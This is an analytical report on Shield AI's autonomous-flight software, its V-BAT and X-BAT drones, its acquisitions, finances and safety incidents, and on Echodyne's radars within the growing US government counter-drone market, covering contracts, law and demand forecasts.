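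A planner then compares routes through the model. It might score each route by its length, the fuel it takes and the time it spends near a threat, and choose the one with the lowest score. To make a drone explore a house, the planner can also lower the score of routes that lead to the edge of the mapped area, such as an open doorway. If someone shuts the door, new readings mark the cubes in the doorway as solid, and the planner looks for another route.

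A controller steers the aircraft along its planned route. Many times a second, it compares the aircraft's position and tilt with the planned ones and adjusts the motors or control surfaces to reduce the difference.

All of this has to happen on time. A drone flying indoors at 10 meters per second moves 20 centimeters during a 20-millisecond calculation. If the calculation stalls for half a second, the drone moves 5 meters and may hit a wall. Hivemind therefore runs on software called EdgeOS, which guarantees that each calculation finishes within a set time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Defense startup Shield AI raises $2B, acquires flight simulation company Aechelon* (2026).

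Shield AI uses Hivemind on its own aircraft and licenses it to other developers. A module called Pilot supplies ready-made parts, and other tools let programmers test a model before they install it on a drone. Customers include Singapore and South Korea. The software business depends on how much of Hivemind actually carries over from one aircraft to another. In principle, much of the mapping and planning can, but the controller needs more rework because a helicopter and a jet respond very differently to commands.

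### Training in simulation, and what Aechelon added

A flight simulator for software replaces both the aircraft and the world around it. It calculates what each sensor would measure and passes the readings to Hivemind. Hivemind sends back control commands, and the simulator calculates where the aircraft would go next. Engineers can repeat the flight with stronger wind, worse light or a jammer in a different place, and use the results to score a program that learns by trial and error. The simulator can also automatically label every image for software that learns to recognize objects, because it already has the position of each truck and tree.

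Software trained to find trucks in simulated infrared images may miss real ones if the simulator makes every truck slightly too warm. Aechelon Technology, which Shield AI agreed to buy in March 2026, specializes in this problem. Its software generates the view from an aircraft, including weather, infrared images and radar measurements. It also makes a digital replica of the Earth from satellite images and radar data.

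Aechelon's background is mostly in training people, and the US military uses its software to train pilots. The company also supports the Pentagon's Joint Simulation Environment. Shield AI completed the purchase in June. Chief executive Gary Steele told Prus that owning Aechelon would connect simulation and deployment in a "closed data loop". Engineers could, for example, compare a recorded V-BAT flight with a simulated one, correct the simulator where the two differ and retrain the software. Shield AI's real flights are useful for this because engineers cannot find a simulator's errors from simulated flights alone.

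Other developers of autonomous systems also use Aechelon's products. Brandon Tseng said they could keep using them, but some will now depend on a competitor for their simulator.

Shield AI did not disclose the price of Aechelon. Some trade reports wrongly gave it as $12.7 billion, which was Shield AI's own valuation in the fundraising it announced the same day.

### Test flights on other companies' aircraft

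The most demanding public tests took place on the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it. Several teams, including Shield AI, supplied machine-learning software for a DARPA program that flew the aircraft from December 2022. In September 2023 software flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human. Two pilots sat in the X-62A ready to take over. DARPA announced in April 2024 that they had not needed to do so during the dogfights, but it did not say which side won.

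These flights removed one doubt about the simulated 2020 contest, because the software had to fly a real aircraft with real sensors. They were still exercises with agreed rules and no live weapons. DARPA's account also covers several teams, so it is weak evidence about Shield AI's software in particular.

People supervise the MQ-20, a jet-powered combat drone made by General Atomics, from the ground. Shield AI has also worked on putting Hivemind on a Kratos BQM-177A target drone and an Airbus H145 helicopter. Mathews called this work "demonstrations, not deployments" and reported that it brought in little revenue. Shield AI also announced a test, which it called groundbreaking, in which Hivemind flew several Kratos Firejet target drones together. According to Sacra, Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft flew with Hivemind in March 2026.

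Shield AI's largest opportunity among these programs is probably the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force wants to fly alongside its crewed fighters. In February 2026 the Air Force said it was using Shield AI's software on Anduril's prototype. A person, who may be in a nearby fighter, assigns a task, and Shield AI's software plans how the aircraft should carry it out. Separate flight software from the manufacturer keeps the aircraft stable and within its limits. The Air Force has kept the mission software separate from the aircraft so that it can change suppliers. This helped Shield AI get its software onto a competitor's jet, but it could also help a competitor replace Shield AI.

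Ryan Tseng told Mathews that Shield AI was working with eight of the Pentagon's 25 main contractors by the end of 2025. Airbus hopes to deliver an uncrewed version of its Lakota helicopter to the Marine Corps within a couple of years. Whether such projects become a large business depends mostly on what the Pentagon buys, because a contractor has little reason to pay for thousands of copies of Hivemind before it has an order for the aircraft.

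### V-BAT in Ukraine

The V-BAT has had a much harsher test in Ukraine, where it did badly at first. Russian forces jam radio links and GPS, and the first V-BATs Shield AI sent did not have Hivemind on board, chief technology officer Nathan Michael told Mathews. The company's engineers then took about eight months to add Hivemind, which gave the aircraft the ability to fly through jamming, a capability Shield AI had announced in 2021.

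The Ukrainians tested the new version in the summer of 2024. For two days, they tried to bring it down with seven jammers. It then flew a 60-mile mission through jammed airspace and found a Russian surface-to-air missile system, which Ukrainian forces hit with a rocket. Mathews reviewed Ukrainian documents that recorded both tests as successes. This is some of the best evidence for Hivemind, because the customer wrote the documents and the tests used the kind of jamming that had defeated the earlier version.

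Shield AI later sent more than 16 V-BATs to Ukraine, most of them bought by European allies. In April 2025 one flew about 80 kilometers into Russian-held territory south of Zaporizhzhia. Over two days it located two headquarters and barracks from which Russians were flying attack drones, and Ukrainian forces destroyed the sites with other weapons under human control.

The company counted more than 35 missions and 200 targets in 2025. DroneXL (2026) reported more than 130 sorties through early 2026, which is consistent with the company's count if some missions took several flights. The totals would be more informative alongside the number of V-BATs that crashed or that Russia shot down.

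Shield AI's autonomous drones still need people on the ground. In 2025 the company had about 30 employees in Kyiv, nearly all former Ukrainian soldiers, who helped plan missions, monitored flights and fixed problems. That April, Russia hit a hangar in the city with two Shahed 136 attack drones. The employees had moved out of it two weeks earlier because their manager worried about the attention the V-BAT was attracting, and nobody was hurt.

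The war helped Shield AI sell the V-BAT elsewhere. The Netherlands, Ukraine and Egypt became customers in 2025, and Steele expected more than half of that year's business to come from outside the United States. Shield AI could build 200 V-BATs a year at its factory near Dallas, and it agreed with the Indian manufacturer JSW to eventually produce them in India.

### X-BAT, a jet that stands on its tail

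The X-BAT takes off the same way as the V-BAT but is about half the size of an F-35. Shield AI presented the design in October 2025, after about 18 months of work. The aircraft would carry out strikes, fight other aircraft, jam radar and gather intelligence. Shield AI (2025) said it would have a range of more than 2,000 nautical miles with a full payload, and that up to three could fit in the deck space of one existing fighter or helicopter.

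The X-BAT uses the General Electric F110, the engine in many F-16s. To rise vertically, an aircraft needs thrust greater than its weight. The F110 produces about 29,000 pounds of thrust with its afterburner on, so the X-BAT must weigh less than that at takeoff, including fuel and weapons.

Control is the harder problem. In normal flight, an aircraft steers using the force of air on its wing and tail surfaces, but that force falls with the square of the speed. At a tenth of the aircraft's usual speed, the surfaces produce a hundredth of the force, and in a hover they produce almost none. The X-BAT therefore steers with its exhaust. Tilting the nozzle 10 degrees directs about 17% of the thrust sideways, which pushes the tail to one side and turns the aircraft around its center of gravity.

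Engineers designed this nozzle, called AVEN, decades before the X-BAT to make fighters more agile (Vallabhaneni, 2026, *The Life of AVEN*). It flew 95 times on an F-16 in the 1990s, for a total of 135 hours, and GE Aerospace refurbished the old hardware for the X-BAT. Those flights are reassuring about the nozzle itself but less useful as evidence about landing, since the F-16 used a runway.

To land, the X-BAT has to turn upright and descend on its exhaust with its wings exposed to the wind. Heather Penney of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies compared the wings to a sail and said it would be an "amazing technical feat" to land reliably in more than a couple of knots of wind. Mike Holmes, a retired general who led the Air Force's Air Combat Command, was more optimistic and pointed out that rockets already land this way. But rocket boosters don't have large wings, and most don't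 have to land on a ship like a destroyer. DroneXL, which reported both views, considered the last ten feet of the descent the riskiest part of the project.

The Navy is paying to find out whether it works. Its RIMES program, which began in February 2026, seeks a drone that can carry 1,000-pound weapons at least 1,400 nautical miles from ships without large flight decks. A drone that returns can carry another load, which matters because a warship has a limited number of missile cells and cannot easily refill them at sea. If the X-BAT's stated range of 2,000 nautical miles is the total distance per flight, it could reach a target 1,400 miles away but could not get back to the same ship without refueling. The farthest target it could reach and return from would be about 1,000 miles away.

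The public and private money came in two stages. In August 2026 the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, committed $50 million, which Shield AI matched. On 8 October the company announced that the Navy had added $150 million to its agreement (Shield AI, 2026). That money came through a Pentagon program for making equipment suitable for export, according to *X-BAT Accelerating Toward First Flight with New Funding* (Satam, 2026). Shield AI matched the $150 million too, bringing the total to $400 million, half of it from the government.

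Shield AI estimates that it needs about $1 billion to get the X-BAT ready for operations, Sacra reported. The Air Force had not invested in the aircraft by August. Penney advised the Air Force to let the Navy pay for the experiment and to buy the aircraft later if it succeeds.

Shield AI has described the X-BAT's market position differently over time. In 2025 it said the aircraft's price was in the same range as that of other Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), according to *Shield AI Unveils Fully Autonomous VTOL Fighter Jet* (2025). By June 2026 it was distancing the X-BAT from CCAs, Aviation Week reported in *Shield AI Distances X-Bat From CCA Market Segment*. Greet (2026) still thought Shield AI was likely to offer the X-BAT for the Air Force's next CCA contract (*Shield AI Reveals First Full-Scale Prototype X-BAT VTOL Fighter Drone*).

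The X-BAT's target price is about $27 million. Shield AI also claimed that the aircraft would cost a tenth as much to buy and operate as the most modern crewed fighters. An F-35A costs roughly $80 million to $100 million, which is only three to four times the X-BAT's target price. Savings on pilots and training might raise that ratio over the aircraft's lifetime, but no one can check that before the X-BAT enters service.

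Shield AI showed the first full-size X-BAT prototype on 3 November 2026. The aircraft had not flown by then, and neither the company nor the aviation press had reported a flight by early December. The prototype went by road from Frisco, Texas, to a test site in Newton, Kansas, for engine runs followed by flight tests. The company had originally expected to fly it in the fall, but a delay of a few weeks or months would be ordinary for a new fighter.

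Shield AI plans a second full-size X-BAT prototype and flight tests until 2028, according to Karaiosifidis (2026), in *X-BAT*. It wants to begin production in 2029 and build 150 aircraft a year. RIMES also aims for an early operational capability with the Navy in 2029, a timeline that Trevithick (2026), in *Navy Doubles Down On X-BAT VTOL ‘Fighter’ Drone Development*, called extremely ambitious. Fighters usually take much longer than three years to get from first flight to service, and Shield AI also has to prove an unusual way of landing.

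### Two injuries, and reports of crashes

The V-BAT has seriously injured people twice. In April 2024, one tipped over during a test with the US Navy. A service member rushed to catch it, accidentally grabbed the propeller and lost the tips of three fingers. Poor phone signal meant it took 45 minutes to reach the emergency services, according to the Navy's investigation, which Mathews obtained through a records request. Shield AI replied that an employee trained in combat first aid treated the injury immediately and began driving the person to the nearest medical facility.

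Investigators found that the company's preflight briefing had too little information on emergency procedures. Its training for a drone that tips over had no practical exercises. The Navy grounded the V-BAT for two weeks. Shield AI then added a warning to the duct around the propeller, required hands-on training, and later introduced launches and landings that need no human help. Ryan Tseng denied that the company had deeper safety problems. Brandon Tseng told Forbes in 2025 that the V-BAT had injured no one when people followed the procedures they had learned, according to eWeek's *Shield AI’s $12.7B Rise Faces Questions Over Drone Crashes, Severed Fingers*.

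On 12 May 2026 a V-BAT propeller caught the hand of a Romanian navy official during a training exercise on a boat off the Texas coast. It severed two of her fingers and fractured a third. Romania's defense ministry confirmed the injury to Reuters, which first reported it three weeks later (Jeans, 2026, *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a $13 billion Silicon Valley military startup*).

The second injury weakens the claim that the changes had solved the problem. It doesn't disprove Brandon Tseng's statement, which excludes anyone who departs from procedure, but a safety record that leaves out human mistakes is of limited use to a navy, because tired people on a moving deck will make them. Removing the need to approach the propeller protects people better than a sticker does. Shield AI had already introduced a way of landing without human help when the accident happened.

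Reuters also investigated the V-BAT's reliability and spoke to 21 former employees, industry executives and investors, according to the UK Defence Journal. A trade summary, UAS Vision's *Whistleblowers Reveal Severed Fingers and 50 Crashes During Shield AI V-Bat Testing*, put the number of crashes at 50. That figure is hard to judge without the number of flights. Fifty crashes in 500 flights would be alarming, but 50 in 20,000 might be acceptable for an uncrewed aircraft still in development. Former employees can have grievances, but they are also among the few people who would know about the crashes. The Coast Guard's four-day test produced good results, but a problem that appears once in a hundred flights could easily not occur in four days.

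### A new chief executive

Gary Steele took over from Ryan Tseng as chief executive in May 2025. Steele had founded the cybersecurity software company Proofpoint, which the investment firm Thoma Bravo bought for $12.3 billion, and later ran the data software company Splunk until Cisco bought it for $28 billion. Peter Levine, a Shield AI board member from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, said the board wanted someone who could sell Hivemind to many other manufacturers.

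The change came in the same month that Forbes reported on the 2024 accident. Ryan Tseng and Levine both told Mathews that it was Tseng's idea. Tseng said he first raised it with the board the previous winter because he doubted that he was the right person to lead a company of 5,000 people, and that the accident had nothing to do with it. Both have an interest in presenting the change as voluntary, but their account is more believable because Ryan Tseng stayed on as chief strategy officer, with responsibilities that included acquisitions. Brandon Tseng remained president.

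Shield AI had about 750 employees after the Sentient purchase in 2024, 1,200 at the end of 2025 and nearly 2,300 by November 2026. Some of the recent growth came from Aechelon, whose employees joined in June.

### Funding, valuations and revenue

Investors more than quadrupled their valuation of Shield AI between the end of 2023 and March 2026. The $28.8 billion valuation came later, with the Echodyne deal. The table combines figures from Beltran, Bloomberg Government and Mathews.

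| Date | New money | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $500 million, including $300 million in equity | $2.8 billion |
| March 2025 | $240 million | $5.3 billion |
| Later in 2025 | $300 million, as an extension of the March round | $5.6 billion |
| March 2026 | $1.5 billion, plus $500 million in preferred equity | $12.7 billion |

The 2025 extension raised the valuation by exactly the amount of cash it brought in, so investors valued the existing business the same as they had in March. In 2026, they valued the business at about twice as much as the year before, even excluding the new money.

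The military contractors L3Harris and Hanwha Aerospace invested in Shield AI in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. A year later, the private equity firm Advent International and JPMorganChase co-led the round. The investment firm Blackstone supplied the preferred equity and was also to lend $250 million. Shield AI must pay the return on the preferred equity and repay the loan whether or not the X-BAT flies.

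Shield AI's revenue in 2025 was about $300 million, $100 million below its target. The company expected revenue to grow more than 80% in 2026, to at least $540 million, without counting Aechelon (Mathews (2026), in *Defense startup Shield AI is projecting more than $540 million in revenue*). The $300 million figure warrants some caution because the company told Fortune in March 2026 that the 2025 figures it had supplied covered a different period and were inaccurate, and the magazine corrected its article.

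The company blamed the $100 million shortfall on the 2024 accident. The two-week grounding could hardly have caused all of it, but Ryan Tseng said many customers had also put off purchases during the investigation. Finance chief Kingsley Afemikhe told CFO Dive that Shield AI was "firmly back on track", although it had pushed back the date it expected to make a profit.

Shield AI had told investors that it would have nearly $750 million in sales and $100 million in profit by 2026, Beltran reported in 2024. Its current sales projection is 28% lower. Revenue is still growing very fast, but someone who relied on the earlier forecast to buy shares in 2023 would have considerably overestimated the business.

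Steele plans to increase revenue by 70% to 100% a year and reach $1 billion in 2028. Even 70% annual growth from $300 million would produce nearly $1.5 billion in 2028, so either the $1 billion target is cautious or the figures refer to different accounting years. Steele also wants half of the 2028 revenue to come from Hivemind, which accounted for about 30% in the year to March 2025.

The $12.7 billion valuation was about 24 times Shield AI's projected revenue for 2026. That would be hard to justify on the V-BAT alone, because a full year's output of 200 drones at $1 million each comes to $200 million, plus whatever the company earns from flying them for customers. But if Shield AI sold 150 X-BATs a year at $27 million each, they would bring in about $4 billion, more than seven times the revenue projected for 2026. That helps explain why investors would put so much money into the company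 before the X-BAT had flown.

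## How drone detection became a large government purchase

Before 2022, Echodyne sold mainly to civilian customers. By June 2026, defense accounted for about 65% of its sales, chief executive Eben Frankenberg told Ruitenberg. Its EchoShield radar came out shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which led armies to seek large numbers of small radars.

### From Ukraine to the World Cup

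Russia began attacking Ukraine with Shahed drones in September 2022. A Shahed is an Iranian-designed propeller aircraft, about 3.5 meters long, that flies to stored coordinates and explodes. Three years later, Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys in a single night. At the front, both armies used much smaller drones, many of them quadcopters carrying a few pounds of explosive, and these became the leading cause of death on the battlefield.

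On 5 March 2026 the State Department awarded Echodyne $14.9 million for four-panel radars and support services in Ukraine, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. awards $14.9M contract for 360-degree radar systems for Ukraine*. Frankenberg puts the price of a large panel at about $160,000, or $640,000 for a set of four, so the award would buy at most 23 sets of that size, and fewer after paying for the services.

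In the United States, the worry was drones that nobody could trace. In December 2023, untraced drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, on and off, for 17 days. *One year in, America's counter-drone task force* (Vincent, 2026) reports hundreds of unexplained incursions around the country over the past few years, some over sensitive military sites. Many sightings are mistakes. When people in New Jersey reported thousands of mystery drones in late 2024, federal agencies concluded that most were lawful drones, ordinary aircraft or stars. But false alarms are also a reason to buy sensors, because without sensors it is hard to show that no drone is there.

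Drone sightings also disrupt airports, which lose money when flights stop. Copenhagen Airport closed for about four hours on 22 September 2025 after drone sightings, and Munich stopped flights on two consecutive nights in early October. Steve Willoughby, who runs the drone office at the Department of Homeland Security, said that one drone on an active runway could cause millions of dollars in economic disruption.

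The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, added much larger costs. Udinmwen (2026), in *Cheap drones caused costly damage during the Iran war*, put the war losses at $3.3 billion and linked them to the US military's counter-drone contracts that September. Frankenberg told Ruitenberg that Ukraine had shown how drones changed war, and that Iran "made it obvious that everything's at risk".

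The 2026 World Cup gave the US government a deadline for improving its defenses against drones. Governors had cited the tournament when they called for state powers to counter drones, according to the National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats*. The Pentagon supplied National Guard units with mobile equipment to detect drones and stop them without shooting. After the tournament, this equipment would go to military bases and other important sites, according to a notice from Joint Base San Antonio in Texas. The World Cup therefore brought some purchases forward, and the Pentagon may buy less for those bases later.

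### A $4 million missile against a $35,000 drone

A Shahed costs between $20,000 and $50,000 by most public estimates. The PAC-3 MSE, the most advanced missile for the US Army's Patriot air-defense system, costs about $4 million. If a Shahed costs $35,000, one missile costs as much as about 114 drones, and crews often fire two missiles at a target to be safe.

The price ratio alone is a poor guide to whether a shot is worth taking, because a $4 million missile is a bargain if it saves a $300 million radar or a barracks full of people. The supply of missiles is a more serious problem. Lockheed Martin built about 600 PAC-3 MSEs in 2025, fewer than the drones and decoys Russia launched in that one night. *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that cheap drones are draining the US military's stock of expensive interceptors abroad.

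Much cheaper defenses exist. An interceptor drone can cost a few thousand dollars, and a jammer uses only electricity. The Pentagon paid $6.1 million for one larger counter-drone system and 210 SmartShooter rifle sights, which help a soldier hit a drone with ordinary bullets, so each sight cost less than $30,000. But a rifle reaches a few hundred meters and a Patriot missile reaches tens of kilometers, so the cheap defenses have to be close to the target and ready in time.

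Suppose an attack drone is flying towards a fuel depot at 50 meters per second. The crew takes 20 seconds to check the camera and decide to act, then launches an interceptor drone that flies at 70 meters per second.

| Distance at detection | Time until the drone arrives | Distance left after the decision | Where the interceptor meets it | Time left if the interceptor misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
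| 1.2 km | 24 seconds | 200 m | About 120 m from the depot | 2 seconds |
| 3 km | 60 seconds | 2 km | About 1.2 km from the depot | 23 seconds |
| 6 km | 120 seconds | 5 km | About 2.9 km from the depot | 58 seconds |

If the crew detects a drone at 1.2 kilometers, it realistically needs a gun or jammer that is already pointing the right way. At 6 kilometers, it can send an interceptor, send another if the first misses, and still have time to use the gun. Late detection is even worse than the example suggests, because an interceptor also needs time to climb and accelerate.

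The radar can also aim the weapon. Frankenberg told Ruitenberg that when Echodyne and Northrop Grumman put a small radar on a chain gun around 2020, it solved tracking problems that cameras alone had not handled well. In *Echodyne says C-UAV radar orders growing by multiple factors*, he told Barton that some customers use one radar to find the drone and direct the weapon, while others get the first warning from a larger network and use an Echodyne radar only for the last stage. Some want four radars on a vehicle, and others want a dedicated one on the turret.

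Armies will need far more radars if they put one on every weapon than if each base shares a few. Frankenberg expects them to put one on every weapon, and says every maneuver unit should have a gun that can defend it against drones. His company would benefit greatly if he is right, but his reasoning is sound for vehicles that move around and can't rely on a network.

### What JIATF-401 buys, and how Domestic Shield works

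In 2020 the Pentagon set up an office for small drones to coordinate the work of the armed services. On 28 August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a new task force, JIATF-401, would replace it (Olay, 2025, *Hegseth calls for anti-drone task force*). Hegseth wanted "speed over process", according to The War Zone. The founding memo, which Small Wars Journal reproduced, directs the task force to deliver counter-drone equipment quickly and to protect US airspace. The Army runs the task force, which reports to the deputy secretary of defense. The Pentagon is due to review after 36 months whether the task force should continue.

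The task force was also expected to oversee counter-drone technology across the Defense Department and perhaps the wider government, according to Breaking Defense (2025). It buys sensors, weapons, jammers and the software that connects them, and runs an online marketplace for federal, state and local agencies and some allies. The first four purchases there came to $13 million, according to an April announcement, *Counter-UAS Marketplace Streamlines Acquisition, First Purchases Total $13 Million* (Scher, 2026). The buyers included US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, and the military task force on the southern border.

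Domestic Shield is the part of this work that protects military bases and critical defense sites inside the United States. The $6.1 million order for rifle sights was one of its early purchases, according to *Joint Interagency Task Force Awards Critical Counter-UAS Contract* from the Department of War, the name the Pentagon now uses. The task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said the purchase did not solve the problem but was a step in the right direction. The task force also assigned two radars to the Washington area and was connecting sensors and weapons at different sites through a software system called Lattice.

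The task force then allocated larger sums, including $158 million for the highest-priority defense sites. Its commitments totaled more than $600 million, according to the San Antonio notice. Joint Base San Antonio also reported that in May 2026 the task force awarded a contract worth up to $500 million for systems that detect, track and attack drones, with a person deciding whether to use lethal force.

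Ceiling contracts let the military order equipment quickly when a base needs it, and AeroVironment's is the clearest example. The company, which makes drones and counter-drone systems, announced a three-year contract worth up to $500 million on 6 July 2026, in *AV Awarded $500 million IDIQ for Support of JIATF-401 Domestic Shield Program* (2026). The sole-source contract, for which no other company competed, runs until June 2029, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DoD awards AeroVironment up to $500 million contract*.

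AeroVironment announced the same day that the task force had ordered the company's Titan MS system for $80.5 million to protect the bases of Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates US bombers and land-based nuclear missiles (AeroVironment's *AV’s Titan™ Selected by JIATF-401 for $80.5 m Award* (2026)). The order used 16% of the ceiling.

On 28 September the task force and the Army awarded ten more ceiling contracts, worth up to $4.15 billion in total. Seven companies received ceilings of $500 million each: Allen Control Systems, Digital Force Technologies, DroneShield, Napatree Technology, RADA Technologies, SRC and L3Harris WESCAM. The ceilings were $250 million each for Echodyne and PVP Advanced EO Systems, and $150 million for SmartShooter. Colonel Tony Lindh, who runs acquisition for the task force, told Lawrence that its ceilings now totaled over $5 billion and that it expected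 to reach $7 billion by the end of October.

By 29 September, the government had legally committed to spend only $50 million under the ten new contracts, or 1.2% of their combined ceiling. That averages $5 million per company, but Lindh gave only the total, so Echodyne's share could be higher or lower. Later orders depend on funding from Congress.

Contract ceilings can help suppliers before any orders arrive. Ross said they let companies raise capital and build inventory, because the companies can reasonably expect the government to keep buying from them. This could help a radar maker with a new factory, but its investors bear the loss if the orders don't come.

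Echodyne's $250 million ceiling, which Swagath reported, covers 36 months, an average of $83 million a year if the government orders the full amount. At the prices Frankenberg gave Ruitenberg, $250 million would buy about 1,560 large panels, or 6,250 small ones at about $40,000 each. Echodyne's new factory could eventually make 6,250 panels in two and a half months, so Domestic Shield can fill only a small part of its capacity.

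### Who may detect a drone, and who may stop one

The civilian part of the US market depends on what the law lets customers do. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security have had powers to act against drones since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions*. DroneXL (2025) also listed the Pentagon among the federal bodies that could disable them. City police could not legally disable drones or use detectors that decode their radio signals, according to Autonomy Global's *Breaking the Law Within the Law*.

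The SAFER SKIES Act gave counter-drone powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defense law. The act also renewed the federal powers through 2028, according to Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026). A rule that took effect on 1 July 2026 explains how local agencies can use their new powers.

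| Who | Detecting and tracking | Disabling or seizing |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized federal agencies | Yes | Yes |
| State and local police and prison agencies | Yes, after online training and certification | Only against a credible threat, after in-person FBI training and separate certification |
| Private owners, such as stadiums and power companies | Passive detection only, according to JIATF-401's guide | No |

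Police with only the first certificate may track a drone and warn its operator, but they can't jam it even in an emergency, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). An officer at a football match who sees on radar that a drone is approaching the stands might therefore have to call a colleague to stop it.

Disabling drones also involves much more paperwork. The agency must notify the FBI at least 30 days ahead and submit an approved plan at least seven days ahead. It must tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching the equipment on, or as soon as practical, and report on the operation within 48 hours. Anyone who knowingly skips the required coordination can face a fine of up to $100,000 per violation. These rules suit a scheduled match much better than a drone that appears unexpectedly over a prison.

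Many police forces will probably start with detection, since the training is online and the certificate is automatic. This favors sensor makers over jammer makers. But radar transmits radio waves, and police need permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio use, before they turn on any counter-drone system that does so.

The FCC granted nationwide permission on 2 July 2026 for only 180 days, until about the end of December. The permission covers systems on a new federal list of approved products, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). Once the government lists specific products in a category, local agencies may buy only those. Being on the list could therefore matter more to Echodyne's sales to police than another kilometer of radar range.

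CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, asked the FCC in August to reconsider. It fears that police jammers will disrupt phones and other lawful signals, and argues that Congress never exempted local agencies from the ban on interference. CTIA objects mainly to jamming, so a victory for it would probably hurt radar makers less than jammer makers. It could still delay radar makers, because the same temporary permission covers both kinds of equipment.

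Police departments also need money to buy drone detection equipment. The Federal Emergency Management Agency is providing $500 million for counter-drone work across 2026 and 2027, and radar qualifies, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *2026 Safer Skies Act Paves the Way for Drone Defense*. Split equally among the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States, that would be about $28,000 each, less than the price of one small Echodyne panel, so most buyers are likely to be states and big cities.

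The Act gives private owners no new power to disable drones. A power company that detects a drone over a substation still has to call the police, who may be half an hour away and may not have the second certificate. A private radar is therefore less valuable than it would be if its owner could disable the drone, although a company can still use the warning to move staff or stop a flammable process.

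### The companies competing to supply sensors

Frankenberg says Echodyne leads the market for small, affordable radars but would not give Ruitenberg its market share. Its closest competitors include the British company Blighter and the Dutch company Robin Radar, which started out tracking birds. RTX, SRC and Thales also sell radars that can detect drones. Frankenberg says these cost $500,000 to $1 million a panel. An EchoShield costs about $160,000. The more expensive radars may detect the same drone much farther away, so price per panel may exaggerate Echodyne's advantage.

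Several competitors have Domestic Shield contracts. The ceilings in the table are those Lawrence and AeroVironment reported.

| Company | Main detection equipment | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Echodyne | Small radars | $250 million |
| RADA Technologies, part of Leonardo DRS | Radars | $500 million |
| SRC | Radars | $500 million |
| DroneShield | Radio receivers | $500 million |
| L3Harris WESCAM | Cameras | $500 million |
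| AeroVironment | Radio receivers and multi-sensor systems | $500 million |

In October, Singsit (2026) reported in *Leonardo DRS wins C-UAS sensing contract for Pentagon’s JIATF-401* that Leonardo DRS, RADA's parent company, had won a contract, probably the one in the table. Australian Defence Magazine's *DroneShield wins JIATF-401 IDIQ contract* (2026) reported DroneShield's contract.

Orders are better evidence of sales than contract ceilings are. SRC reported an initial order of $10.24 million for its Gryphon radar on 6 October, according to Nexithon Technologies' *JIATF-401 Puts $4.15B of Counter-Drone IDIQs on the Shelf* (2026). That is less than Echodyne's State Department contract for Ukraine and about an eighth of AeroVironment's Titan order. Nexithon also wrote that about $500 million of radar work had "moved" under the contracts by 7 October. Eight days earlier, the government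 had obligated only a tenth of that amount for all types of equipment, so the $500 million is more likely a ceiling than a total of orders.

Some of these competitors are also potential partners, because a radar and a radio receiver cover each other's weaknesses. AeroVironment competes with Echodyne for Domestic Shield money and also puts Echodyne radars on its laser weapons. At the Eurosatory defense show in June 2026, Echodyne counted its radars on at least 29 exhibitors' stands. Echodyne can therefore gain when a competitor that uses its radars wins an order.

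### Could demand grow tenfold by 2030?

At the same show, Frankenberg told Ruitenberg that demand for affordable short-range radars could grow tenfold by 2030. He estimated the market at tens of thousands of panels today and expected it to reach hundreds of thousands. Tenfold growth in four years would average 78% a year.

Independent forecasts are much lower, though they measure money and Frankenberg was counting panels. Two of the forecasts include weapons and jammers as well as sensors.

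| Forecast | What it covers | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Frankenberg | Small short-range radars, in panels | 10 times by 2030 |
| MarketsandMarkets' *Drone (UAV) Detection Market worth $3.34 billion by 2031* (2026) | Drone detection | $1.14 billion in 2026 to $3.34 billion in 2031, or 2.9 times |
| MarketsandMarkets' *Counter-UAS System (C-UAS) Market worth $29.70 billion by 2031* (2026) | All counter-drone equipment | $9.17 billion to $29.70 billion by 2031, or 3.2 times |
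| Fortune Business Insights' *Counter-UAS Market Size to Hit USD 55.25 Billion by 2034* (2026) | All counter-drone equipment | $11.60 billion in 2025 to $55.25 billion in 2034, or 4.8 times |

The drone-detection forecast is the closest match. It implies that spending will grow about 24% a year, reaching 2.4 times its 2026 level by 2030. If the average panel price halved over that period, 2.4 times the money would buy nearly five times as many panels. For it to buy ten times as many, the average price would have to fall by about three-quarters, which would take Echodyne's small panel from $40,000 to below $10,000.

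At today's prices, Frankenberg's forecast is far above the independent estimates. Even 200,000 small panels would cost $8 billion, more than twice what MarketsandMarkets expects the world to spend on all drone detection in 2031. Echodyne's factory alone could make $1.2 billion worth of radars a year if it ran at full capacity and made only small panels, slightly more than the whole detection market in 2026.

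His estimate that customers worldwide now buy 20,000 radars a year is also a little odd. The new factory will raise Echodyne's capacity tenfold, from about 3,000 panels a year to 30,000, so Echodyne, the market leader, would have had at most about 15% of sales. That is possible in a market with many small suppliers, but he may have been counting radars already in use, or including much simpler ones.

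The research firms' forecasts could be too low. The firms sell these forecasts and explain little of their method in these announcements, and a sudden change in how armies fight is hard to predict from past sales. The Domestic Shield ceilings for Echodyne, RADA and SRC alone total $1.25 billion over about three years, about $417 million a year. If the government ordered the full amount, one American program would account for more than a third of the detection market that MarketsandMarkets estimates for 2026. That estimate is low unless much of the $1.25 billion goes unused.

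Frankenberg has an interest in a high forecast. He made it while opening a factory, and he told Ruitenberg that Echodyne was open to an acquisition. But he sees orders before a research firm does, and Echodyne had moved its entire 2027 expansion forward to 2026, an expensive step it probably wouldn't have taken just for publicity.

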